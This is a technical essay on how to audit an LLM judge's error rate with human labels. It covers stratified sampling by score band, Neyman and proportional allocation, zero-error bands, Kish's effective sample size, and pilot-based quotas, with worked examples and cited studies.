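Reviewers' mistakes distort the measured error rate most, relative to the true rate, in the bands where the judge is confident. If the judge is wrong on 40% of borderline outputs and reviewers mislabel 10% of them, the measured error rate is 42%, because reviewers miss real errors in 4% of the outputs and report false ones in 6%. If the judge is wrong on 0.2% of outputs in a confident band, a reviewer error rate of 1% raises the measured rate to 1.2%, six times the true figure.

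Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the benefit of sampling heavily near the threshold, because the variance of the estimate depends on the labels the auditor receives, including the wrong ones. In the earlier calculations, Neyman allocation saved about two-thirds fewer labels when the error rate in the confident bands was 1% than when it was 0.2%. Careless reviewing could therefore remove most of the advantage even if the judge were almost always right when confident.

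Taking the majority verdict of three independent reviewers would reduce an individual error rate of 7.6% to about 1.6%, but it requires three ratings per output. In the confident bands, the auditor can use fewer ratings by sending further reviewers only the outputs where the first reviewer disagreed with the judge. These reviewers should not see the earlier verdicts. This method misses cases where the judge and the first reviewer made the same mistake, but such cases will be very few if their mistakes are independent and both are rare. In the borderline band, they are common enough that the auditor should also recheck a random sample of the outputs where the judge and the first reviewer agreed.

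### Data that would settle the question

Auditors could largely settle how well a judge's score shows where it errs by publishing its error rate in each score band, with separate rates for outputs on which reviewers agreed and disagreed. They would need at least two independent ratings of each output in a random sample from each band, with the threshold as a boundary between bands. They should also report the number of labels in each band.

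Auditors need large samples from the confident bands. If an auditor finds no errors among n labels, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 150 error-free labels to show that the rate is below 2% and about 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%. Jev's best result, three errors among 106 top-band verdicts on USR-PC without the "engaging" criterion, is compatible with any rate from about 0.6% to 8%. In the 10,000-output example, the 0.2% split gives a large gain at the low end of that range and a clear loss at the high end.

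The rates would also have to come from more than one task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judge confidence had not tested whether a recalibration fitted on one task works on another. If it usually does, auditors could reuse published error rates to plan a new audit; otherwise, they would need labels from the outputs they are about to audit.

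## What very different sampling rates cost

Adding labels near the threshold stops being worthwhile once it leaves too few for the confident bands. Suppose the auditor of the 10,000 outputs labels 50 clear fails, 400 borderline outputs and 50 clear passes. The borderline sampling rate is then 40%, 36 times the rate in the other two bands.

Reviewers would expect to find 1, 160 and 2 errors in the three strata, or 163 among 500 labels. Without weights, the estimated error rate would be about 33%. Weighting brings the expected figure back to 6.7%, but the estimate is imprecise.

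| Score band | Labels | Weight | Effect of one more error on the estimate | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fails | 50 | 90 | 0.9 points | 33% |
| Borderline | 400 | 2.5 | 0.025 points | 2% |
| Clear passes | 50 | 90 | 0.9 points | 65% |

The standard error is 1.55 percentage points, compared with 1.12 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample of about 260 would have been as precise. Labelling the other 600 borderline outputs would reduce the standard error only to 1.53 points, because nearly all the variance comes from the 100 labels in the confident bands.

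The same split would work well for a different judge that got only 0.2% of verdicts wrong in each confident band. The standard error would be 0.47 points, compared with 0.72 for proportional allocation. But the auditor can't reliably tell the two judges apart with 50 labels per band.

### When a band shows no errors

A band with a 2% error rate will show no errors in 50 labels 36% of the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, as with the two-label strata described earlier. In about 5% of audits with this split, both confident bands would show no errors. The estimate would then be about 4.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 4.5%, well below the true 6.7%. Over many audits, ordinary 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 88% of the time, and most of the intervals that missed it would be too low.

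In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Yi Liu describes the same problem in measuring how many YouTube videos break the site's rules. In a toy example with 1,000 samples, the low-risk group often had no violations, and the calculated standard error was then 40% too small on average. With 10,000 samples, the group averaged 6.7 violations, but about a third of the time it had five or fewer, and the standard error was then at least 9% too small.

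If n labels from a band contain no errors, the band's error rate could still be as high as the 3/n limit given earlier, known as the rule of three. The limit comes from setting the chance of finding no errors, (1 − e)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the error rate e, which gives about −ln(0.05)/n. With 50 labels, the limit is about 6%. That rate among the 4,500 clear fails would mean 270 errors, adding 2.7 points to the overall error rate.

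The limit has to be higher to hold for several bands at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a simple, conservative version, ln(M/0.05)/n for M bands with n clean labels in each. With n = 50, the limit is 7.4% for two bands and 10.6% for ten.

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 trials without an event. Even if the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean trials in a row is only 22%. An auditor who wants to show that a band's error rate is below 1% should therefore plan for more than 299 labels and expect to find a few errors.

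### Better intervals and minimum quotas

A Wilson interval still gives a sensible range when a band has no observed errors. It contains every candidate error rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. If there are no errors among n labels, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 7.1% with 50 labels.

To combine the bands, the auditor can multiply the distance from each band's estimate to its upper limit by the band's share of outputs, square the results, add them and take the square root. This gives the distance from the combined estimate to its upper limit, and the same calculation with the lower limits gives the distance to its lower limit. If the samples from both confident bands contain no errors, the combined interval runs from 3.5% to 8.6%, which contains the true rate.

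Yi Liu compared three types of confidence interval on synthetic data with five strata and rare violations. Ordinary intervals performed poorly with fewer than about 100,000 samples. Jeffreys intervals, which in effect add half a violation and half a non-violation to each stratum, missed the true rate too often in small samples because they pulled the estimate up. A stratified version of the Wilson interval was slightly wider than necessary. YouTube's team found it worked well for their videos.

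Setting a minimum number of labels for each band makes it less likely that an audit will find no errors in a band that has them. A 95% chance of finding at least one error requires 149 labels in a band with a 2% error rate and 74 in a band with a 4% error rate. The Neyman split of 157, 122 and 221 labels meets both minimums, but the 50/400/50 split meets neither.

The auditor could also base the quota on how much uncertainty a clean band would leave in the overall error rate. If a band holds 45% of the outputs and the auditor will accept at most one percentage point of uncertainty from it, then 0.45 × 3/n = 0.01, so n is 135. A band with 5% of the outputs would need 15 labels. Both quotas are far higher than the minimum of two per stratum that Liu and colleagues used in their replayed evaluations.

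Auditors should count the labels that reviewers return toward each quota, not the labels they request. Yi Liu points out that reviewers may start with the riskiest items, in which case most of the missing labels would be for low scores. Dividing by the number of labels returned in each band corrects for this if the missing labels within a band are a random subset.

### Kish's effective sample size

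Survey statisticians often summarise the cost of unequal weights as an effective sample size, using a formula from Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

*weightflow* (2026), which describes an R package for survey weighting, also writes this as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) explains that the result is usually interpreted as the size of a simple random sample with the same variance. For the 50/400/50 split, the formula gives 10,000² / (100 × 90² + 400 × 2.5²), or 123.

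The table compares Kish's figure with the number of labels a simple random sample would actually need to give the same standard error. The borderline error rate is 40% throughout.

| Split of labels | Kish's figure | Actual, confident bands 2% and 4% wrong | Actual, both 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 / 50 / 225 (proportional) | 500 | 624 | 776 |
| 157 / 122 / 221 (Neyman for 2% and 4%) | 437 | 780 | 1,664 |
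| 112 / 275 / 113 (Neyman for 0.2%) | 275 | 553 | 2,517 |
| 50 / 400 / 50 | 123 | 259 | 1,807 |

The first Neyman split is as precise as 780 random labels, but Kish's formula gives it an effective sample size of only 123, as if 63 labels were wasted. The formula uses only the weights. *balance* (2023), the paper behind a Python package for weighting survey samples, notes that it assumes no correlation between weights and outcomes. In these audits, the auditor gives outputs different weights because their outcomes are likely to differ. The formula would be exactly right if every band had the same error rate, so 123 is the effective sample size for a judge whose scores don't help predict its errors.

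The effective sample size can never be larger than the number of labels, as *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) points out, so it cannot show any gain from choosing well which items to label. It is also the same for every quantity the auditor might estimate, although *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) warns that one weighted sample can suit one quantity and be disastrous for another. Compared with proportional allocation, the 50/400/50 split lowers the standard error of the borderline band's error rate from 6.9 points to 2.4, but raises that of the clear passes from 1.3 points to 2.8.

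After labelling, the auditor can estimate the actual effective sample size by dividing p(1 − p) by the squared standard error, where p is the estimated error rate. But this calculation fails when the auditor finds no errors in some bands. If both confident bands in the 50/400/50 split showed no errors, it would give 6,400, while Kish's figure would still be 123 because it doesn't depend on the labels. A low Kish figure is a useful warning that a few labels carry most of the weight, but it is a poor measure of precision.

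### Pinterest's risk-based sampling

Pinterest has used very unequal sampling rates every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Each item gets a selection priority:

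priority = viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵞ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's safety models. The exponent ν controls how strongly the system favours widely viewed items, and γ controls how strongly it favours risky ones. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities.

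To correct for the unequal chances, the system divides by p:

prevalence = sum of (views × violation / p) / sum of (views / p)

Both sums run over the sampled items, and "violation" is 1 or 0. When both exponents are 1, each sampled item counts roughly in proportion to 1 divided by its risk score, so an item scored 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one scored 0.9.

Pinterest's system oversamples high-risk content rather than borderline content, because sampling priority keeps rising up to the highest score. The labels come from an LLM. Pinterest checks the LLM against majority votes of three human reviewers before launch and sends a random subsample to people afterwards. Pinterest's experience is therefore useful evidence about sampling and weighting, but not about how well a judge's verdicts match human ones.

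Over a year of daily runs, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. The dashboards show Kish's effective sample size alongside the interval width and the share of violations found. For a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend trying γ at 0 and 1 for a few days, then using the smallest value that finds enough violations and keeps the effective sample size above a target.

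They tested different values of γ on 300,000 synthetic items, about 0.5% of which were violations, with 10,000 labels per sample and 500 samples per setting. The table shows selected results. The effective sample size for γ = 0 follows from the formula, because all the weights are then equal.

| Exponent on the risk score (γ) | Kish's figure, as a share of the labels | Interval width, relative to γ = 1 |
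|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | about 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | about 0.85 |
| 4 | about 0.01 | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, compared with 1.9% at γ = 1, but the estimate was much less precise. A few items with low risk scores had such large weights that they dominated each estimate. The study tested no value between 2 and 4, so it doesn't show where the results start to get worse.

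Kish's figure was a poor guide to the best exponent. It fell by about 80% between γ = 1 and γ = 2, while the interval became about 15% narrower. If the auditor used Kish's figure in place of the number of labels, as Dobi and colleagues do in their planning formula, the predicted interval would be 2.3 times as wide. At γ = 4, however, the figure correctly indicated a problem.

The best exponent depends on how the risk score relates to the chance of violation, so 2 is not a general limit. In the synthetic data, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.5% chance of violation and a score of 0.9 to a 99% chance. Because the chance rises much faster than the score, squaring the score brings the sampling rates closer to the square-root rule. If the score were already a calibrated probability of a rare error, the best exponent would be about 0.5.

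### Unequal rates inside proportional bands

An auditor can also keep each band's number of labels proportional to its size and vary the sampling rates only within bands, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) do in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. Within each band, the chance of selecting an item is proportional to a score raised to a power between 0.25 and 1, and the estimate weights each label to correct for the unequal chances. Proportional allocation prevents a band from getting too few labels because its items were wrongly scored as safe.

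In the running example, the auditor would still label 225 clear passes but choose more of those with lower scores. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of the 1,000 lowest-scoring clear passes and 2.3% of the other 3,500. Sampling the lower group at about twice the rate, in line with the square-root rule, would cut the variance of the band's estimate by 12%. If the errors were spread evenly, the same rates would raise it by 10%.

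Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on conventional classifiers. The table shows how many times smaller the MSE was than with simple random sampling.

| Data and number of labels | Classifier's error rate | Proportional strata | Score-based sampling | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.5% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 500 | 18.9% | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
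| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 1.0% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Private industrial data, 500 | 0.4% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private industrial data, 2,500 | 0.4% | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination was particularly useful on the breast cancer data, where score-based sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. On a smaller set of digits with 80 labels, however, score-based sampling alone did better, with an advantage of 3.44 over random sampling compared with 2.20 for the combination. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also prove that the combination beats proportional strata only if the score-based sampling reduces the average variance within strata, which a misleading score may not do.

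They use proportional quotas because they consider Neyman allocation impractical without labels to estimate each stratum's variance. But the replayed evaluations described earlier used unequal quotas set from scores alone, often with some gain. The study doesn't compare its method with such quotas, so it doesn't show whether an auditor would do better to vary the rates between bands or within them.

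### One sample for many segments

If the auditor records each labelled output's weight, they can use one sample to estimate error rates for many segments, such as languages or task types. The estimate for a segment is the total weight of its labelled errors divided by the total weight of all its labelled outputs. Pinterest uses one daily sample to estimate prevalence by country, age of content and part of the site, and stores each sampled item's views in every segment.

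Very unequal rates leave some segments with few useful labels. A language with 1,000 outputs spread over the bands in the usual proportions would get about 5, 40 and 5 labels from the 50/400/50 split. Its standard error would be about 4.9 points, compared with 3.2 under proportional allocation. If all 1,000 outputs were clear passes, the language would get about 11 labels from the split, compared with 50 under proportional allocation.

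For small segments, the auditor can instead apply each band's error rate from the whole audit. If a language has 30% borderline outputs and 35% in each confident band, its estimated error rate is 0.35 × 2% + 0.30 × 40% + 0.35 × 4%, or 14.1%. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that does this for about 100 experiments a day. It uses one labelled sample to estimate the rate of violations, or of some other attribute, in each score range, then applies those rates to each experiment's mix of scores. For difficult categories, it merges score ranges until each has a minimum number of labels and positives.

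In about 300 comparisons with direct LLM labelling, the system's 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time. A figure somewhat below 95% is expected because the direct estimates also had sampling error. But in an experiment that filtered out high-scoring items, the system estimated drops of 27% and 36% in two categories, compared with 19% and 24% from direct labelling.

The method relies on a given score meaning the same thing in every segment. Xu and colleagues warn that AI-generated images may be more common among art than among home decor with the same score. A judge that makes more mistakes in one language would bias the estimate in the same way, and the interval would not reveal it. Using the segment's own labels avoids this bias but gives a noisier estimate.

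### Moved thresholds and new scores

Human labels remain usable when a developer changes the judge's threshold. The auditor recalculates the judge's verdict on each labelled output and compares it with the existing human label. Each output keeps its original weight because its chance of selection hasn't changed, so the new estimate of the error rate is still unbiased.

Suppose the developer raises the threshold so that the 1,000 lowest-scoring clear passes now fail, although humans would pass 90% of them. With the 50/400/50 split and the original bands, the standard error rises from 1.55 to 2.8 points, because the clear-pass band now includes outputs on both sides of the threshold. Splitting that band at the new threshold brings the standard error back to about 1.5 points. But only about 11 of the 1,000 outputs whose verdicts changed have labels, so the audit provides little information about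 the judge near its new threshold.

A different problem arises when the judge's scores change. Suppose a new version of the judge gives borderline scores to 1,000 outputs. Of these, 700 came from the old borderline band, and the audit labelled 280 of them. The other 300 came from the old confident bands and have only three or four labels, each with a weight of 90. The new band has about 283 labels, but Kish's effective sample size for it is only 35.

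Survey statisticians call such units stratum jumpers. *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys* (2021) notes that these units can make weights extremely variable and skew the distribution of estimates, especially for small groups. Black's US Census Bureau paper, *Changes in Sampling Units in Surveys of Businesses*, also warns that changed units can have a large and possibly erroneous influence on estimates. An auditor who expects a new judge version should therefore avoid very low sampling rates in any band. Using a few wide bands also helps because, as Yi Liu notes, fewer items change bands when the scores change.

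A score can also become less informative before the auditor draws the sample. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by making the risk scores of violating and harmless items more alike. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift. Kish's figure hardly changed, rising slightly under severe drift, while the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. They therefore recommend monitoring the number of violations alongside Kish's figure. Whenever the risk model changes, Pinterest also compares estimates from samples based on the old and new scores.

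Known sampling rates apply only to the set of outputs the auditor sampled from. If the developer deploys a new model, weights based on those rates cannot make the old labels representative of the new model's outputs. The auditor must then label a new sample or assume that the error rate in each score band has stayed the same.

### How unequal the rates can safely be

Each band's contribution to the variance is inversely proportional to its number of labels. If every band gets at least half the labels it would get under proportional allocation, the variance is at most twice as high and the standard error at most 41% higher, whatever the judge's error rates are. More generally, if every band gets at least a fraction λ of its proportional number, the standard error is at most 1/√λ times what it would be under proportional allocation.

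The table applies this limit to the running example, with equal sampling rates in the two confident bands.

| Borderline rate relative to confident rate | Split of labels | Standard error, confident bands 2% and 4% wrong | Standard error, both 0.2% wrong | Highest possible standard error, relative to proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 / 50 / 225 | 1.00 points | 0.72 points | 1.00 |
| 3 | 188 / 125 / 187 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.10 |
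| 6 | 150 / 200 / 150 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 118 / 264 / 118 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| 36 | 50 / 400 / 50 | 1.55 | 0.47 | 2.12 |

In this example, sampling borderline items at three to six times the rate of confident ones improves precision in both cases. If the judge is wrong on 2% and 4% of items in the confident bands, going beyond about eight times makes the audit less precise than proportional allocation. Even if it is wrong on only 0.2% of items in those bands, going from six to ten times improves precision very little.

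Mixing in some equal-rate sampling, as Zrnic and Candès do, guarantees such a limit. Yi Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample from the ordinary distribution. Averaging the 50/400/50 split with the proportional one gives about 137, 225 and 138 labels. With this split, the standard error is 0.98 points in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

To test whether similar ratios are safe in practice, researchers could take a set of judge verdicts with complete human labels and simulate audits that sample borderline verdicts at one to 50 times the rate of confident ones. They should report how often the intervals contain the true error rate as well as the MSE, since an audit can look precise only because it found no errors in a thinly sampled band. They should also repeat the test after moving the threshold and after replacing the judge. AttributedQA would be a reasonable place to start,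 but testing judges that are wrong only a few times in a thousand when confident would require much larger datasets.

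## Setting the sampling rates from earlier labels

If the judge score is a poor guide to where the judge errs, the auditor can use a first round of human labels, called a pilot, to roughly estimate the error rate in each score band. The auditor then uses these rates to divide the remaining labels among the bands. The pilot leaves fewer labels for the main round, so it is worthwhile only if the better allocation more than makes up for the difference.

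### A pilot and a final round

In the 10,000-output example, the auditor might use 100 of the 500 labels for the pilot.

1. The auditor labels a random sample from every band in proportion to its size: 45 clear fails, 10 borderline outputs and 45 clear passes.
2. The pilot results give an estimated spread for each band. If reviewers find 1, 4 and 2 errors, the estimated error rates are 2.2%, 40% and 4.4%, and the standard deviations are 0.15, 0.49 and 0.21.
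3. Neyman allocation of the full budget with these values gives quotas of 159, 118 and 223. After subtracting the pilot, the auditor draws another 114, 108 and 178 outputs.
4. The auditor combines the two rounds within each band, then weights the bands by their share of the outputs.

These quotas are close to the ideal 157, 122 and 221 because this pilot found about the expected number of errors in each band, which many pilots will not do.

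### Updating the quotas as labels arrive

Bennett and Carvalho (2010), in *Online Stratified Sampling*, applied this idea to evaluating web-scale classifiers and revised the quotas repeatedly instead of once. They estimated precision, the share of items a classifier accepts that belong to the class. For an LLM judge, this would be the share of passed outputs that humans would also pass.

In Microsoft's patent on the same method, *Online stratified sampling for classifier evaluation*, the evaluator divides the items into score bands, labels a few from each, and estimates the precision and variance. If the overall estimate misses the target margin of error, for example two percentage points at 95% confidence, the evaluator draws more labels by Neyman allocation, using the latest estimated standard deviations. The process repeats until the estimate meets the target twice in a row. Bennett and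 Carvalho's algorithm beat simple random sampling and other stratified sampling methods, and reduced the labels needed for the same precision by about 20% on average.

Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every batch makes it less reliable, because the auditor is more likely to stop when the estimated variance happens to be too low. Requiring two successes in a row reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 agent runs each and recalculated the interval after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Confidence sequences, which are series of intervals designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%, but their final intervals were wider on average.

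Katariya, Iyer and Sarawagi (2017), in *Active Evaluation of Classifiers on Large Datasets*, changed the strata as well as the quotas. They objected that fixed score bands are only as good as the scores, so they used the incoming labels to learn which features group items of similar accuracy. Their estimates had 15% to 62% less error than those from existing approaches. They also smoothed each stratum's estimate with labels from neighbouring strata. With their settings, each label from the nearest strata counts half as much as one of the stratum's own. A score band with no errors in ten labels, next to a band with four in ten, would then have an estimated error rate of 13% instead of zero. That is far too high for the clear fails, but it would get them more labels. An auditor who uses the smoothed rates only to set quotas, and not in the final estimate, avoids adding their bias to the result.

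### Why small pilots mislead

A few error-free labels provide very little information about the error rate in a band where errors are rare. The table gives the chance that a pilot finds no errors.

| Pilot labels in the band | Judge wrong on 0.2% | Wrong on 2% | Wrong on 4% | Wrong on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 66% | 20% |
| 45 | 91% | 40% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 82% | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |

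If a band shows no errors in the pilot, its estimated standard deviation is zero and Neyman allocation gives it no more labels. If the auditor pilots ten labels in each of the three bands, there is a 54% chance that both confident bands show no errors. If that happens, all 470 remaining labels go to the borderline band, and the confident bands' estimated error rates stay at zero. As in the earlier 50/400/50 example, the auditor would then typically report an error rate of about 4.0% instead of 6.7%, with too narrow an interval.

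The minimum quotas described earlier prevent the worst of this. They also leave fewer labels for the pilot to redirect.

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, worked out when a pilot-based split is worse than ignoring the pilot. They studied experiments with a treatment group and a control group, where ignoring the pilot means putting half the participants in each. In an audit, the two groups correspond to two bands of equal size.

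With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the pilot-based split was worse than an equal one whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range was 0.81 to 1.23. For a strongly skewed distribution, the range widened to 0.49 to 2.22 with a pilot of 20 and 0.64 to 1.61 with a pilot of 50.

The skewed case is more relevant to judge errors. The ranges widen with kurtosis, which is high when much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, 15 for the skewed one, and about 48 for the right-or-wrong outcomes in a band with a 2% error rate.

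A pilot can do little in such cases, as the two confident bands in the running example show. Their standard deviations differ by a factor of 1.4, and the best split of a given number of labels between them would reduce the variance by only 3% compared with an equal split. With 100 pilot labels in each band, a split based on the pilot would on average give a slightly higher variance than an equal split, even if the auditor followed Cai and Rafi in splitting equally whenever either estimated standard deviation was zero. A pilot can more easily detect the much larger difference between the borderline band and the others, but the score often shows that difference already.

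In Cai and Rafi's setting, a pilot-based split can also at best halve the variance, which shortens the confidence interval by about 30%, while the possible loss has no upper limit. The gain can be larger with more than two bands or bands of unequal size, as in the earlier example where it was 69%. Cai and Rafi suggest moving the pilot-based split part of the way back towards an equal one, which kept most of the benefit in their simulations when the groups differed.

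### Three ways to combine the labels

Liu and colleagues tested pilots on the same fully labelled data they used for fixed quotas. They used a fifth of the labelling budget for a proportional pilot, or two labels per stratum if that came to more. For each AttributedQA system, the pilot took 50 of the 250 labels, five in each of the ten score bands.

They combined the pilot and final labels in three ways, which are easiest to see in one AttributedQA band of 100 answers:

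- **Completion** counts the five pilot labels only for themselves and uses the final labels to estimate the other 95 answers. The final labels therefore get 95% of the weight, however few there are.
- **Composite** fixes the weights before the pilot, at 20% for the pilot average and 80% for the final average. These are the weights that would treat every label equally under proportional quotas.
- **Pooling** takes a plain average of all the labels in the band.

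Completion and Composite are unbiased even if the pilot determines the final quotas, but both can waste information. If the pilot leads the auditor to draw only two more labels from a band, those two get 80% of the band's weight under Composite and 95% under Completion. Even with proportional quotas, Completion's MSE was about 19% higher than that of a single proportional sample, which Composite and Pooling matched exactly.

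Pooling the pilot labels with later ones uses the labels more efficiently, but biases the estimate when the pilot's outcomes affect the quotas. Suppose the judge is wrong on 4% of outputs in a band, and the auditor labels ten, stops if there are no errors, and labels 200 more otherwise. If the auditor stops, the estimate stays at 0%. If the pilot finds an error, its error rate is at least 10%, but the extra labels correct most of the excess. Over many audits, the estimated error rate averages about 1.5%, well below the true 4%.

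Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, avoid this bias differently. Their method updates each item's chance of selection after every batch, but it weights each label according to the item's chance when it was drawn, so later results cannot change the weight. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimate approaches the true value as labels accumulate, provided the weights do not become too extreme. The method was better than or competitive with four alternatives, including stratified sampling, in all but one of seven tests.

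### Learned quotas against score-based quotas

Liu and colleagues compared three rules for setting the final quotas. The first kept the quotas proportional. The second, "score-only", used the variance implied by the judge's scores. The third, "learned", used the pilot to estimate how much the gap between the human label and the judge's score varied in each band. It took the square root of each estimate to make the quotas less extreme, and went back to proportional quotas if any estimate was zero.

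How well learned quotas appeared to work depended on how the labels were combined. Compared with a single proportional sample, they reduced the MSE for 14 of the 19 AttributedQA systems with Pooling, one with Composite and none with Completion. Pooling introduced a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points, but its lower variance usually offset the bias.

With Pooling, score-only quotas beat a single proportional sample for 17 of the 19 systems and learned quotas for all 19. The auditor could have set the score-only quotas before the pilot, so using the pilot's results to set quotas had no benefit.

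The proportional first round still helped, because it guaranteed every band some labels regardless of its score. When Liu and colleagues set the whole budget from the scores, the MSE for Post + reranking rose by 71.7%. When they allocated a fifth of the labels proportionally first, it rose by 25%. An auditor can get the same protection in a single round by mixing proportional and score-based quotas.

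Liu and colleagues then averaged the learned quotas with each of the other two. The table uses Pooling throughout and compares every rule with score-only quotas. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a 95% interval contained the true value.

| Final quotas | Systems with lower MSE than score-only | Median MSE, relative to score-only | Coverage across the 19 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
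| Score-only | – | 1.00 | 93.75–95.08% |
| Learned | 0 | 1.10 | 75.24–91.22% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 | 1.02 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half learned, half score-only | 17 | 0.93 | 88.09–93.54% |

Averaging the learned and score-only quotas gave the best estimates for most systems, with MSE about 7% lower at the median. This is the study's best evidence for using a pilot, but it comes from one dataset, and the ordinary intervals were too narrow.

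On the preference data, the same average beat score-only quotas in only one of eight combinations of target and judge (the Chatbot Arena average with Qwen's scores). Learned quotas alone never beat a single proportional sample on these data, and increased the MSE by up to 60%. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, at least one of the 40 strata had an estimated spread of zero in every simulated pilot, so the learned rule always fell back to proportional quotas and the pilot never affected the allocation.

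### Why the intervals are too narrow

With learned quotas and Composite, the estimate and its estimated variance are both unbiased, but Liu and colleagues' 95% intervals still contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The estimated variance was right on average because a few very large values offset many small ones. In 27% to 46% of the simulated audits, depending on the system, it was less than half the true variance. Intervals computed from the true variance, which an auditor would not know, contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

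With learned quotas and Pooling, using the true variance raised coverage only to between 87% and 95%. Also removing the bias brought coverage to about 95% for every system.

The bias could be worse in an audit of judge errors. These tests estimated the share of answers that humans accepted, which is equivalent to a pass rate. If an auditor misses errors in both confident bands, the missed false fails make the estimated pass rate too low and the missed false passes make it too high, so the two biases partly cancel. But both kinds of missed error make the estimated error rate too low, so those biases add up. An auditor who uses a pilot to set quotas should therefore prefer an unbiased combination or test the coverage of Pooling on the error rate.

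### What to compare an adaptive method with

Active selection gives each output its own sampling rate, and how well it appears to perform depends heavily on the method it is compared with. In the same runs, RobustASI, the robust version of active statistical inference, beat its own equal-rate control for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems but beat proportional sampling from score bands for only four.

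The equal-rate control used the same pilot and score correction but did not stratify by score. For the system called Post-4, RobustASI's MSE was 10% lower than the control's and 11% higher than the score bands'. The control's MSE was therefore about 23% higher than the score bands'. Selecting uncertain answers removed only a little over half of the extra error from not stratifying.

The control tests whether selecting uncertain items helps within this method, which is useful to researchers. An auditor who already has scores needs to know whether the whole method beats a simple stratified sample. On the preference data, RobustASI did not beat the score bands in any of the eight combinations. Liu and colleagues also tried changing the model RobustASI used to predict errors, and no version beat the score bands for more than four AttributedQA systems.

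In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues propose seven ways to choose outputs for checking LLM judges. They report up to 41% better precision than random sampling when estimating the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the judge's scores agree with human ones. That gain is useful to an auditor who would otherwise sample at random, but here too, some of it might come from stratifying by score.

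### Whether an earlier audit can replace the pilot

An auditor who has audited the same judge on another system could use the labels from that audit to set the quotas instead of running a pilot. Whether this is safe depends on what else the auditor uses the old error rates for.

Ameur and colleagues show what can go wrong when an evaluator uses them to correct a new system's pass rate. Even if the judge treats identical outputs identically, its average error rates change when the new system produces different kinds of output. The bias in the corrected pass rate is

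[true pass rate × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − true pass rate) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

Suppose an earlier audit found that the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9. A new agent takes longer to finish its tasks, and on these longer runs the judge's sensitivity is only 0.7, while its specificity is still 0.9. If the new agent really succeeds 60% of the time, correcting the judge's pass rate with the earlier figures gives 45%, and collecting more labels for the old agent would not fix this error.

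In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, this correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, even though it used the exact old error rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and it ranked the agents correctly in none of 250 runs. Labelling a random sample of the new agents' runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. The errors might be smaller or larger with real agents and live judges.

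Matching the old and new outputs more closely helps, but takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, task type and tool use. With 600 labels from earlier runs, the groups with enough labels covered only 21% of the new runs on average. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when reviewers labelled a random 12% of the new runs.

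Using an old audit to set quotas is much less risky than using its error rates in the estimate. Suppose the old audit found that the judge was wrong on 0.2% of outputs in both confident bands and 40% of borderline ones, while the rates for the new system are those in the running example. Applying the old rates directly would give an error rate of 4.2% instead of 6.7%, however many outputs the auditor scored. Using them only to divide 500 new labels among the bands would leave the estimate unbiased, with a standard error of 1.06 percentage points, compared with 1.00 under proportional allocation.

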